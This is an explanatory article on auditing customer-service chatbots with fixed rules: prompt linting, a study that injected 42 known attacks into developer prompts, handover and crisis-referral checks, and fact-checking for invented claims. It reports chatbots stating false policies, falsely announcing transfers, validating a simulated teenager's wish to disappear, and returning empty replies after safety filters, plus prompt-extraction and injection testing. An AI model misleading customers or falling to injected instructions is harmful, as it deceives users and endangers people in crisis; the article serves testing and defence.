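According to Mason, fixed rules could find 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. But this assumes that the blocks already have correct labels, and labelling them is much of the work. The figure also doesn't measure recall, because it covers only the 21 problems already found, and nobody has independently searched the same prompt for problems that Arbiter missed.

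Some instructions contradict each other without using opposing words. Gemini CLI's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before every use of a tool. It also limited the output to fewer than three lines and banned routine descriptions of tool use. On a task that needs several tools, the assistant can't explain each use and stay within the limit. To detect this, a rule would have to calculate how many sentences the explanations require and compare that with the line limit.

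That finding came from Arbiter's other method, in which a series of language models read the prompt and note anything interesting. The models produced 152 findings about the three prompts for 27 US cents, not counting one pass that ran on a subscription. In a correction of October 2026, Mason acknowledged that no one had recorded whether each finding was right, so the method's precision is unknown. It is cheap enough for almost any company to try, but someone has to check the findings.

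### Open to injection

The post on tianpan.co cites, as one reason to use linters, a finding that more than 10 percent of over 2,000 developer prompts were vulnerable to prompt injection. The figure comes from *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair* (Rzig, Paul and colleagues, 2025). Although the title describes linting, the paper's tool, PromptDoctor, found the vulnerable prompts by running them on a model.

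A developer prompt is a piece of text inside a program, often with slots for the user's input. Rzig and colleagues started with the PromptSet collection, removed very short and non-English prompts, and drew a sample of 2,173 from the 40,573 that remained. They then tested each prompt in four steps:

1. They put one of 42 known attacks into one slot.
2. They filled any other slots with plausible text that a language model had written.
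3. They sent the result to GPT-4o.
4. They searched the reply for an unusual string that the attack was meant to produce.

They repeated this for every attack and every slot, and found that 10.75 percent of the prompts were vulnerable. A linter that only reads the text could not have measured this.

The percentage also depends on the sample, which included 378 prompts with no slots. This test could not attack those, so about 13 percent of the prompts with slots were vulnerable. Because the researchers drew similar numbers of prompts for each number of slots, prompts without slots made up 17 percent of the sample, compared with about half of the full collection. If they did not adjust for this, the share of vulnerable prompts in the full collection is probably well below 10 percent. A later conference version, *Developer Prompts in Practice*, reports the same percentages but gives the sample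 as 2,320 prompts.

A linter could at least flag risky slots, the places in a prompt where user text is inserted. A post on tianpan.co suggests looking for slots in the middle of an instruction, or slots without markers to separate the user's text from the company's. This seems sensible, but the post doesn't test how often such slots are vulnerable. The rule also wouldn't help with the shop's original prompt, which has no slots. Customers' messages reach the model separately and can still contain attacks.

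PromptDoctor can also try to repair a vulnerable prompt. A language model writes five new versions, the tool tests each with the same attacks, and the process repeats up to ten times. For 41.81 percent of the vulnerable prompts, the tool found a version that resisted all 42 attacks. These versions might still fail against an attack outside the set, or on a model other than GPT-4o.

### Lint scores and behaviour

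Some linters combine their findings into a score. Burani's *System Prompt Linter* applies about 20 rules and gives a score out of 100. The page shows 100 before the user enters any text. An empty prompt contains no mistakes for such rules to find, but a chatbot given an empty prompt would perform poorly as a shop assistant.

None of the research described here tests whether prompts with better lint scores produce better replies. Patsakis and colleagues leave open whether the differences they measured affect what a bot does, and Mason notes that a contradiction may or may not lead to wrong behaviour. The developer of another free tool, also called *System prompt linter*, warns that a clean result doesn't mean the prompt works.

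The best indirect evidence comes from *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which gave 14 open models sets of instructions that could not all be followed and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the model followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of cases. So a real contradiction in a system prompt probably affects behaviour, and the model is more likely to follow the earlier instruction. In the shop's draft, the bot might therefore follow "brief" over "thorough", though those two instructions conflict less strictly than the ones tested.

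Removing every contradiction from the prompt would not prevent all conflicts. When the conflicting lines were in different messages, models followed the first line in only 23 to 63 percent of cases. Every model in the Qwen family followed the later line in most conflicts with a policy in the system message. A linter can't check for these conflicts, because the customer has not written anything yet.

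The evidence for other rules is weaker, and some of it counts against them. Mason cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues on instruction files for programming assistants. Files written by language models lowered the assistants' success rate and raised costs by 20 to 23 percent, and the researchers concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. Several of PromptLint's rules suggest adding examples, constraints or instructions for unusual cases. Accepting every suggestion could therefore make a bot worse, even though PromptLint would report fewer problems.

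Patsakis and colleagues give another reason to be careful with rules that only require certain text to be present. In a subset covering all 62 vendors, 35 vendors had at least one defence against prompt injection, most often just an instruction not to reveal the prompt. A rule requiring this instruction would have passed those prompts, yet many were in the collection because someone had extracted them. The collection can't show how often the instruction works, because it doesn't include prompts that stayed secret.

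A prompt's wording can affect how well it works. Rzig and colleagues also used PromptDoctor to rewrite 100 question-answering prompts, keeping the versions that scored best on artificial test data. With GPT-4o, 37.1 percent of the prompts improved on a separate set of artificial tests, and some got worse. With two Llama models, 71 percent improved. But PromptDoctor selected the new wording by running it, so the results do not show that following lint rules would have produced the same wording.

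A company can run a similar test on its own bot. It would send the same customer questions before and after fixing the problems the linter found, asking each several times because replies vary, and count the wrong answers. For the shop's draft, filling in the return period on line 4 should clearly lower the count, but replacing "some" on line 11 may not change it.

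## How can a scanner detect that a route to a human is missing?

A linter can report that a prompt has no section headed "Handover", but a customer reaches a person only if the bot recognises that she needs one, can transfer her, and does so.

To report that a route to a human is missing, a scanner needs a list, written in advance, of what should be there, and it has to search every place where each item could be. A rule that checks whether something is present can stop at the first match. In a log, a rule for missing items also needs a time limit that gives the bot enough time to act.

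To detect a missing handover, a rule has to recognise that a customer needs a person and then check whether a transfer followed. It reports nothing when it misses the customer's request, and raises a false alarm when it misses a transfer that took place. A rule that recognises 60 percent of requests for a person will therefore find only about 60 percent of the requests that went unmet, however well it recognises transfers.

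### The required list

The company first lists its escalation triggers, the conditions under which the bot must hand the conversation to a person or an emergency service. Each trigger needs an escalation path, which is a working route such as a tool, a queue or a phone number.

IBM's *Connecting to a live agent*, part of its documentation for chatbot builders, separates planned escalation from fallback escalation. Planned escalation covers topics a company knows to be sensitive, such as account breaches, data deletion, legal disputes, refunds, and health or safety. Fallback escalation is for conversations where the bot can't solve the problem or the customer asks for a human.

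For the kitchenware shop, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "I would rather speak to a person" | Staff chat, or a callback when the shop is closed |
| Repeated failure | Two unsuccessful answers to one question | Staff chat, or a callback when the shop is closed |
| Danger to the user | An injury, an unsafe product, talk of suicide | An emergency or crisis service, then staff |
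| A matter the bot may not decide | A refund above 50 dollars | A supervisor |

Repeated failure is difficult to detect with a rule. The bot in IBM's example keeps replying "I don't understand", but an LLM will usually produce another fluent answer instead. The rule has to rely on other signs, such as near-identical replies or a customer rephrasing the same question.

What counts as dangerous depends partly on the business. If the customer's leaking kettle is electric, the leak could hurt someone, so her conversation contained a trigger at 14:02, before she asked for a person. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorts mental health crises into six categories, so a list of phrases about suicide would miss some of them.

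### Does the prompt state each trigger and its destination?

The prompt check searches the system prompt for each trigger on the list, then looks for a destination near it. The shop's original prompt contains none of the four triggers. It lets the assistant offer refunds up to 50 dollars but has no instruction for larger ones.

A rule that passes any prompt containing "human", "manager" or "supervisor" would miss the problem. The shop's prompt would pass because it contains "without asking a supervisor for approval", even though that phrase describes when the assistant need not involve anyone.

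Suppose that the manager now adds these instructions:

> Use transfer_to_staff if a customer asks for a person, if you have failed twice to answer a question, or for refunds above 50 dollars. If anyone may be in danger, give the emergency number first, then use transfer_to_staff.

The prompt now includes all four triggers. A thorough rule would still report a fault, because the last sentence mentions an emergency number without giving it. The model would probably supply one from its training, but it could be the number for the wrong country.

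The prompt check can also raise false alarms, because some platforms handle requests for a person outside the prompt. Salesforce describes a default setting for its voice agents in which a classifier recognises the request and the system immediately starts a handover. A bot with this setting needs no prompt instruction about explicit requests, but the company must still check the other handover triggers.

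### Does the configuration hold a working path?

The configuration check compares the destinations in the prompt with what the company has set up. The manager's new instructions name a tool called `transfer_to_staff`, but the shop's bot has only one tool, for looking up orders. The scanner can report this error with near certainty because it only has to check whether the names match.

Once the tool exists, the scanner can follow the path further:

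1. Does the tool send conversations to a queue that exists?
2. Is anyone assigned to that queue during the hours when the bot answers customers?
3. What happens when nobody is available?

The last question is easy to forget because people usually test a handover during working hours. Social Intents' *Setting Up Escalation to Human Agents* describes an offline flow that takes the visitor's contact details. Amigo's *Monitoring and Alerting* describes phone calls in which the caller does not reach a person if no operator is available. The system logs the event, the bot becomes more cautious, and staff review the call afterwards.

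Settings alone can't prove that a route to a human works. The queue may still be assigned to someone who has left the company, or a phone number may be out of service. The company can find such faults by sending the bot test requests at different times of day and seeing who answers.

### Does a transfer follow the trigger?

The log check looks for a transfer event within a set number of turns after each trigger. In the shop's original log, no transfer follows the customer's request at 14:05, so the rule reports a failure.

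The case is harder if the manager publishes the new instructions but forgets to add the tool. The next customer who asks for a person gets the reply, "I'm transferring you to a colleague now." The assistant can't transfer anyone, so the customer waits and then leaves, and the log contains no tool call.

A rule that reads only the replies will probably count this as a success. The refused-request detector in chatbot-auditor, for example, accepts a first reply that merely confirms a transfer. The table compares it with a rule that requires a transfer event:

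| First reply after the request | What happened | Reply rule | Event rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help you right here." | No transfer | Failure | Failure |
| "I'm transferring you to a colleague now." | No transfer | Pass | Failure |
| "One moment, please." | Transfer to a colleague | Failure | Pass |
| "I'm transferring you to a colleague now." | Transfer to a queue that nobody answers | Pass | Pass |

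The table is for a reply rule whose list contains "transferring you" but not "one moment". Both rules miss the case where no one answers the queue. To catch it, the scanner has to check whether a human agent ever sent a message, which may be recorded in the help-desk system instead of the bot's log.

Some bots promise that a person will get in touch later. A demonstration bot for local councils, described in the UK Cabinet Office's *Step 8*, replies to some requests with "I cannot help with that one directly. A council officer will follow up." It also creates a case for the officer. Because the wording is always the same, a scanner can find every promise with an exact match and check that each one has a case. A second rule could report cases that nobody has answered after, say, three days.

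The number of replies to allow before a handover depends on the trigger. chatbot-auditor allows only one reply after a request for a person, so it reports a failure if the bot first asks for an order number to pass on to staff. Salesforce recommends this kind of preparation before a handover, including verifying the account or opening a support case. Allowing two or three replies would avoid many of these false alarms, but the scanner would also take longer to report a bot that keeps asking questions. Someone in danger should get the emergency number in the next reply.

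### The request that nobody recognised

All of these log rules depend on recognising the trigger. chatbot-auditor looks for requests for a human by comparing the customer's message with a list of lower-case phrases, which according to its documentation include "speak to a human", "real person" and "manager". Several ignored requests in one conversation raise the severity to critical. The recommended response is "override", the library's most urgent action.

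The front page of chatbot-auditor has a quick-start example with six messages. A customer asks for a refund, and the bot sends a link to a help page. The customer replies that he has already read it and asks, "Can someone process it?" The bot sends the link again, the customer writes that this is useless, and the bot sends it a third time. The tool lists two findings, a repeated answer and a silent departure. It does not list a refused request for a person, even though its default set includes a detector for that.

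Most readers would probably understand "Can someone process it?" as a request for a person because the bot has just failed to process it, but the phrase list evidently has no match for it. A company can supply its own list, but adding "can someone" would also flag "Can someone else collect my parcel?" The meaning depends partly on the bot's earlier reply, so the words alone aren't enough.

Other lists also miss requests for a human and match unrelated messages. Genesys' *Example Keyword Set Category*, written for call-centre software, includes "let me speak to", "I want to speak" and "a manager". None of these would match "I would rather speak to a person", the request in the shop's log. The list also includes "I want to talk", which would match "I want to talk about my order", and "a manager" would match "I'm a manager at a restaurant and I need twelve pans".

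When a customer presses a button labelled "Speak to a person", a scanner can detect the request without interpreting the customer's wording, because each press creates an event with a fixed name. For typed requests, a company could use a model-based judge that reads the previous few messages. It could also review conversations that staff eventually took over to see how those customers had asked for a person.

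A scanner that recognized every request for a human would still miss people who need help but don't ask for it. The fixed rule in the IBM study of commercial chatbots relied partly on such requests, and it missed many of the conversations that needed a person. The scanner has to use the repeated-failure trigger to catch many of the cases where nobody asks.

### Do chatbots refer users in crisis?

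A scanner can detect a referral to a crisis line more easily than a transfer to a human, because the reply contains the service's name or number. Several recent studies tested how reliably chatbots give these referrals.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots by having one researcher pose as a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The chatbots recognised the need for professional care in 60 percent of the conversations but gave a specific referral in only 36 percent. General assistants gave a specific referral in 73.3 percent of their conversations, compared with 11.1 percent for companion chatbots, which people use for social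 contact.

A later test found a much higher rate. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements of suicidal thoughts, which clinicians had written at three levels of severity. In 99.7 percent of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply referred the user to outside help, nearly always to a specific service. The two results are not directly comparable because Nepal and colleagues tested more recent models, included only suicidal thoughts, and also counted general advice to contact another person.

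The script then had the user decline help. It sent another refusal each time the chatbot repeated its referral, up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

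A scanner that checks only the first reply would give almost all of these conversations the same result. Checking later replies would reveal the differences, but it is unclear what the rule should require, because Nepal and colleagues do not know how persistent a chatbot should be. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the user changed the subject. A rule that counted referrals would rate Gemini far higher than the Claude models. Across all the chatbots, only 2 percent of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

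In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) looked at the quality of referrals in more detail. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and specified what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models judged the replies of 25 models against these criteria. The judges' majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

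Models that met every criterion for recognising the crisis still missed at least one required step towards getting the user help in 35.3 percent of conversations. But when the researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, they found some route to human help in 94.5 percent, though it was often incomplete or generic. This suggests that models offered no route at all in roughly 2 percent of the conversations where they recognised the crisis.

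In the same sample of 200 conversations, 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service, so a rule that only checks for such a mention would have passed about three-quarters of the replies that the judges considered incomplete. In 21 percent of the multi-turn conversations, an earlier reply had offered a route to a human but the final one did not, so whether these pass depends on which replies the rule checks.

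Rein and colleagues also found that one model returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of all conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2 percent of the conversations in their "escalation pattern" category but only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide. A log scanner should treat an empty reply after a danger trigger as a failure, because a rule that searches only for harmful wording would miss it.

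A reply can also contain the right crisis line number and still do harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a reply from Grok 4.3 that gave two crisis lines while validating a simulated teenager's wish to disappear. Frances (2026), in *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, interviews two developers who argue that keyword filters can't catch such failures, because the harm is in how the chatbot relates to the user. They propose long simulated conversations judged by criteria from clinical psychology. They want to sell these tests to AI companies and have not yet validated them, but the Grok example supports their point about keywords.

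Reviews reach different conclusions partly because the tests set different standards. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, which covers 11 studies, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots gave an adequate response. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots gave crisis resources in tests that imitated how teenagers talk about suicide, often indirectly and over several messages. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44 percent of the time. Indirect language is particularly difficult to detect with a phrase list, because a listed phrase may not appear in any one message.

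A shop's bot may behave differently from any of these. Nepal and colleagues used no system prompts, and Rein and colleagues used a standard instruction for a helpful assistant. An instruction to be brief, or to discuss only kitchenware, could shorten or suppress a referral. The shop would have to test its own bot, and include a refusal and a change of subject in the test.

### Laws that require a route

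Two American states require referrals to crisis services, but only from companion chatbots. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars companies from operating such a chatbot without a protocol for suicidal users. The protocol must include a notification that refers these users to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these notifications they issued. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

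New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a referral to crisis services. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's Attorney General enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

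SB 243 and the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* both exempt systems that a business uses only for customer service. The kitchenware shop's assistant would be exempt in both states, but it might not be if the shop also encouraged customers to chat with it about their personal lives.

Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025 (BOE, 2025), bans companies from making answering machines or similar systems the only way to reach them. A customer using a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any moment, from the start. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A customer dissatisfied with the answer can ask for a supervisor.

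The Spanish law covers basic services, such as energy, water, transport and post, with special rules for telecommunications and finance. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above 50 million euros or a balance sheet above 43 million euros. Companies bear the burden of proving that they comply. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and its preamble mentions six months to adapt. However, the Balearic employers' association CAEB puts the period at 12 months in *Monlex informa sobre Ley 10/2025 de atención al cliente* (2026), and the certification company Kiwa gives a deadline of 28 December 2026 in *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

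A scanner could verify some of these duties:

| Law | What a scanner can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whether the protocol is online, whether test messages produce a referral, how many referrals the logs contain | How many users in crisis received no referral |
| New York | Whether test messages produce a referral | Whether the company's efforts are "reasonable" |
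| Spain | Whether the bot offers a person at each stage, how long customers wait | Whether staff have the training that the law requires |

California's yearly count is easy to produce, but a low number could mean either that few users mentioned suicide or that the chatbot failed to recognise those who did. The duty to refer also does not specify what should happen after a user declines. All 17 chatbots in the test by Nepal and colleagues gave a referral in practically every conversation, including those that dropped the subject one message later.

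A program can check Spain's time limit using the times in logs, but lawyers must first settle what the limit means. The law requires that 95 percent of requests for a person get an answer, "on average", in under three minutes. Suppose a company receives 100 requests and answers 90 of them after one minute and ten after ten minutes. The company fails if the limit applies to each request, because only 90 percent got an answer in time, but it passes if the limit applies to the average wait, which is 1.9 minutes.

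The program must also include requests that nobody answered. If it calculates waiting times only from completed transfers, it leaves out the woman with the kettle and every customer whose request the scanner did not recognise.

### When the bot escalates too often

A bot could pass almost every check by transferring every customer immediately, but the company would then gain little from having it. According to a book chapter from Manning, a technical publisher, frequent requests to speak to a person instead of the bot raise costs and can undermine the business case for the bot.

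Unnecessary transfers also harm the customers who need a person. Suppose the shop has one employee on chat, each conversation takes five minutes, and ten customers an hour need to speak to her. Those conversations fill 50 minutes of each hour. If an oversensitive rule sends her five more customers an hour, she has 75 minutes of work an hour and the queue keeps growing. A company subject to the Spanish law could soon exceed the three-minute limit because of customers who never asked for a person.

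The Manning chapter recommends "opt-out retention", which means trying to keep customers who want to leave the bot. A log scanner would report many of these attempts as refused requests. One offer of help seems reasonable if the customer can decline it and get a transfer in the next reply. Repeated offers are what the detector is meant to find, and they would be hard to reconcile with a right to reach a person at any moment.

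Companies can reduce transfers without obstructing them. According to the chapter, customers who leave early often doubt that the bot can help, while those who leave later may have been poorly understood or faced a badly designed dialogue. A scanner can record the turn at which each request occurs. If most of the shop's requests follow questions about faulty kettles, better instructions on that topic should reduce the number of requests.

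The consequences of a false alarm also differ between triggers. A false danger alarm that only adds a phone number to the reply takes no staff time, so the company can use a broad phrase list. The list should still have limits, because Nepal and colleagues cite work arguing that crisis resources in the wrong place can make a chatbot less helpful. For example, a customer who writes "this blunt knife is killing me" is only complaining about the knife. For repeated failure, every alarm takes up an employee's time, so the company has more reason to wait for a second or third failed answer.

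## Can fixed rules catch invented facts?

The kitchenware shop's assistant wrongly told a customer that she could return her kettle within 30 days. The correct answer would have had the same grammar and confident tone and differed only in the number of days, so a rule that looks only at the wording has to flag both answers or neither.

IMDA describes hallucination as output that is incorrect or fabricated when checked against universal facts or specific sources, such as company policies. A rule that compares output with a reference set can detect hallucination, but only if the set covers the claim.

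### Comparing claims with a table

A scanner with a table of approved facts can check a reply in four steps:

1. It finds sentences that probably contain a claim, using patterns for prices, dates, periods and promises.
2. It extracts the value and converts it to a standard form, so that "$12" and "twelve dollars" become the same amount.
3. It works out what the value refers to, usually from nearby words such as "return" or "delivery".
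4. It looks up that subject in the table and compares the two values.

Matching a value to its subject is probably the hardest part. In "After delivery you have 14 days in which to return it", "delivery" is closer to the number than "return". If the shop delivers in 3 days, a rule that picks the nearest subject will compare 14 with 3 and report an error in a correct sentence.

chatbot-auditor's fact check uses a simpler method that doesn't extract values. As chatbot-auditor's *Knowledge bases* explains, the company lists each subject with one correct phrase, and can add other names for the subject. The check then sorts the bot's messages like this:

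| What the message contains | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A listed subject and its correct phrase | No finding | None |
| A listed subject without its correct phrase | Contradiction | Critical |
| A typical factual claim, but no listed subject | Unverifiable | High |

The patterns for typical factual claims cover prices, opening hours, availability and policy periods. If the company supplies no table of facts, or an empty one, the check can't find contradictions and reports every message that matches a pattern as unverifiable, at medium severity. Oddly, when the company adds its first fact, the severity of every claim about other subjects rises from medium to high.

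Suppose that the shop's table has one entry. The subject is "return period", its other name is "return it", and the correct phrase is "14 days". The check would treat four possible replies as follows:

| Reply | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You can return it within 14 days." | Yes | No finding |
| "You can return it within 30 days." | No | Contradiction, critical |
| "You can return it within two weeks." | Yes | Contradiction, critical |
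| "Our copper pans work on every induction hob." | No | Probably no finding |

The check gets the first two right. It wrongly flags "two weeks" because that reply mentions returns without the exact phrase "14 days". The shop can't easily fix this, because the table allows several names for each subject but only one correct phrase. The check misses the false claim about copper pans because the subject isn't in the table and the claim contains no price, opening time or policy period to match a pattern. If the assistant had instead invented a product and said it was in stock, the availability pattern might have caught the claim, but the check would have marked it "unverifiable", as it would a true claim about stock.

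The check can also approve a false reply. "You can return it within 30 days, and we refund you 14 days later" passes because it contains both "return it" and "14 days". But the check reports "Bring your receipt when you return it" as a critical contradiction, even though that reply doesn't state a return period.

Short names for a subject make such mistakes more common. The documentation's sample table lists "hours" as another name for a shop's opening hours. The documented rule would flag "Your parcel will arrive within 48 hours" as a contradiction, because it mentions "hours" but not "9 AM to 6 PM on weekdays".

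The first few entries in a fact table will probably catch most of the errors, because customers ask about returns far more often than about most subjects. The documentation's claim that a table with 500 facts catches 500 times as much as a table with one therefore seems optimistic. Each new entry can also add false alarms.

### Promises

chatbot-auditor has a separate policy check for promises. It first looks for phrases such as "I'll process", "you will receive" and "within X days". The company supplies a list of phrases that the bot may use in a promise and a list of forbidden ones:

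| What the promise contains | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden phrase | Violation | Critical |
| An allowed phrase | No finding | None |
| Neither | Unverifiable | High |

Without these lists, the check reports every promise as unverifiable, at medium severity, so the company can at least see what its bot has promised.

A phrase can't capture a policy's conditions, however. chatbot-auditor's *Configure a policy base* gives the example "I'll process your refund within 3 business days." This would be correct for damaged goods if the policy allows three days for them, but false for a customer under a general five-day rule. The tutorial's sample policy allows both "within 3 business days" and "within 5 business days", so the check would approve the promise to either customer.

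The same policy forbids "free of charge" but allows "free shipping on orders over $50". If the bot writes "We ship orders over $50 free of charge", the scanner reports a critical violation, even though the statement is true.

The tutorial recommends starting with ten allowed and ten forbidden promises, then reviewing the unverifiable ones and adding to the lists. It also includes a short program that collects sentences from a help page if they contain words such as "refund", "ship" or "guarantee". Each sentence becomes an allowed phrase, so a promise counts as allowed only if the bot copies the sentence in full, which an LLM that writes its own replies would rarely do. For real use, the tutorial recommends having a language model extract short policy statements.

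A company can also fill the lists and the fact table from a live source, such as its billing system. This keeps them current, but old logs need to be checked against the facts that were true at the time. Suppose the shop extended its return period from 14 to 30 days in September. A scan in October would flag all of August's correct replies as contradictions and accept the assistant's false one. Each entry therefore needs the dates when it was true.

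### Comparing a reply with the retrieved document

The document the bot retrieved can also serve as the reference set, so the company doesn't have to maintain a table. A rule extracts the numbers and names from the reply and reports any that don't occur in the document. The shop's returns page contains 14 but not 30, so this rule would have caught the false reply about the kettle.

A reply may repeat an order number from the customer's message or a delivery date from a tool's result, so the scanner has to search those too. Calculated values are harder to check. If a customer bought a pan on 3 March and the assistant correctly says she can return it until 17 March, the number 17 may not appear anywhere else in the log.

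A number can also appear in the document but refer to something else. Suppose the returns page allows 14 days for a refund and 30 days for an exchange. If the assistant promises a refund within 30 days, the rule finds 30 on the page and doesn't flag the error. The rule also misses any errors the assistant copies from an outdated page.

### Does the order or the link exist?

Some claims contain an identifier, such as an order number, a web address or the name of a court case. If there is a complete list of real identifiers, a rule can check the claim's identifier against it without interpreting the rest of the sentence.

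The shop has such a list for its orders. If the assistant writes 51837 instead of 51873, the lookup will usually find no such order. But 51837 could be another customer's order, so the rule should also check that the order belongs to the person in the conversation.

There is no complete list of web pages, so a link check needs more steps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a typical one:

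1. A program requests the page in the way a browser would.
2. If the server returns an error or doesn't answer, the program counts the link as dead. It makes an exception for error 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors.
3. It searches for an old copy of each dead page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web.
4. If it finds a copy, the link is out of date. If it finds none, it counts the link as invented.

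*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses much the same test. Both papers describe their counts of invented links as lower bounds, but the counts could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved is classed as invented once it goes offline.

A support bot usually needs to link only to the company's own site, so the company can check each link against a list of its own pages and skip the archive.

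### Invented software packages

Researchers have measured existence checks most thoroughly on software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models. A program extracted the package names from the answers and looked them up in the registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the mentions referred to nonexistent packages. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones, using models from 2023 and 2024.

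Churilov's first versions of the paper reported higher rates because the existence check made mistakes. They compared the names with saved lists from 2025. For the revised version, Churilov searched the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a package as absent only if every search agreed. About a third of the 3,445 supposedly invented names dropped out:

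| Why the name no longer counted | Names |
|---|---|
| It was a scrap of code and not a package name | 696 |
| The registry's naming rules would not allow it | 231 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 161 |
| It was the correct name for using a real package in code, which can differ from the name for installing it | 54 |
| The evidence was unclear | 21 |

Most of these mistakes came from extracting the names, and far fewer came from the outdated lists. A company that checks order numbers could have a similar problem if its pattern also matches postcodes or parts of phone numbers.

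The date of the lookup also matters. Within about six months of the first test, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 remaining names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A scanner that looked up those 25 names afterwards would have found real packages and reported nothing. Attackers can register invented names and wait for programmers to install the packages, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware. A lookup should therefore return whether the package exists, when it was created and any malware reports.

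### Invented references

References to publications are harder to look up than packages, because a reference has several parts and any of them may contain an innocent mistake. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and references that nobody could verify. Their counts give these rates:

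| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Even the most cautious tool flagged more than a quarter of the good references. HalRef did no better than a program that flagged all 104 references, which would have a precision of 32 percent. It is built for papers in one academic association's format, which may explain some of its errors. The sample is small, and 65 of the references came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers.

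Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes partly to incomplete databases and partly to the difficulty of extracting references from PDF files. A scanner for chatbot replies wouldn't have the PDF problem, because the log contains plain text.

A stricter definition of "invented" reduces false alarms. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined suspicious references in 2,950 conference papers by hand. A reference counted as invented only if no matching publication turned up, or if the closest one differed in at least two details, such as the title and the authors. This rule is meant to avoid accusing people over a typing error, so it misses some invented references.

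Badalova and Mayr also summarise two much larger studies. In The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues reported checking about 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and finding 4,046 fabricated ones, or roughly one in 24,000. Fabricated references were so rare that even a very low false positive rate would have produced more false alarms than true cases, so the researchers filtered the results and confirmed them by hand. Zhao and colleagues measured how many references had no match before language models became common, then counted only the increase since then. This corrects for gaps in the databases, but it can't identify which references are invented.

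*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and reports that lawyers, clerks and judges still do most of the checking by hand. A lawyer can also cite a real case for something the court never decided, and that citation would pass a lookup because the case exists.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Air Canada's chatbot made a similar mistake in November 2022, when it gave a false answer with a working link. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the bot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications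 after the trip.

Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and could not get the reduction afterwards. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

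chatbot-auditor cites this as a case of a refund that a chatbot fabricated. The tribunal didn't establish that, because Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the false answer. A comparison rule would work the same way in either case.

An existence check would have passed the reply because the link worked. The policy check in chatbot-auditor could have caught it if "already travelled" had been on the list of forbidden phrases. The check would have classed the reply as a promise because it contained "within 90 days", and as a critical violation because it also contained the forbidden phrase. But if the bot had written "after your trip" instead, the check would have missed the same mistake.

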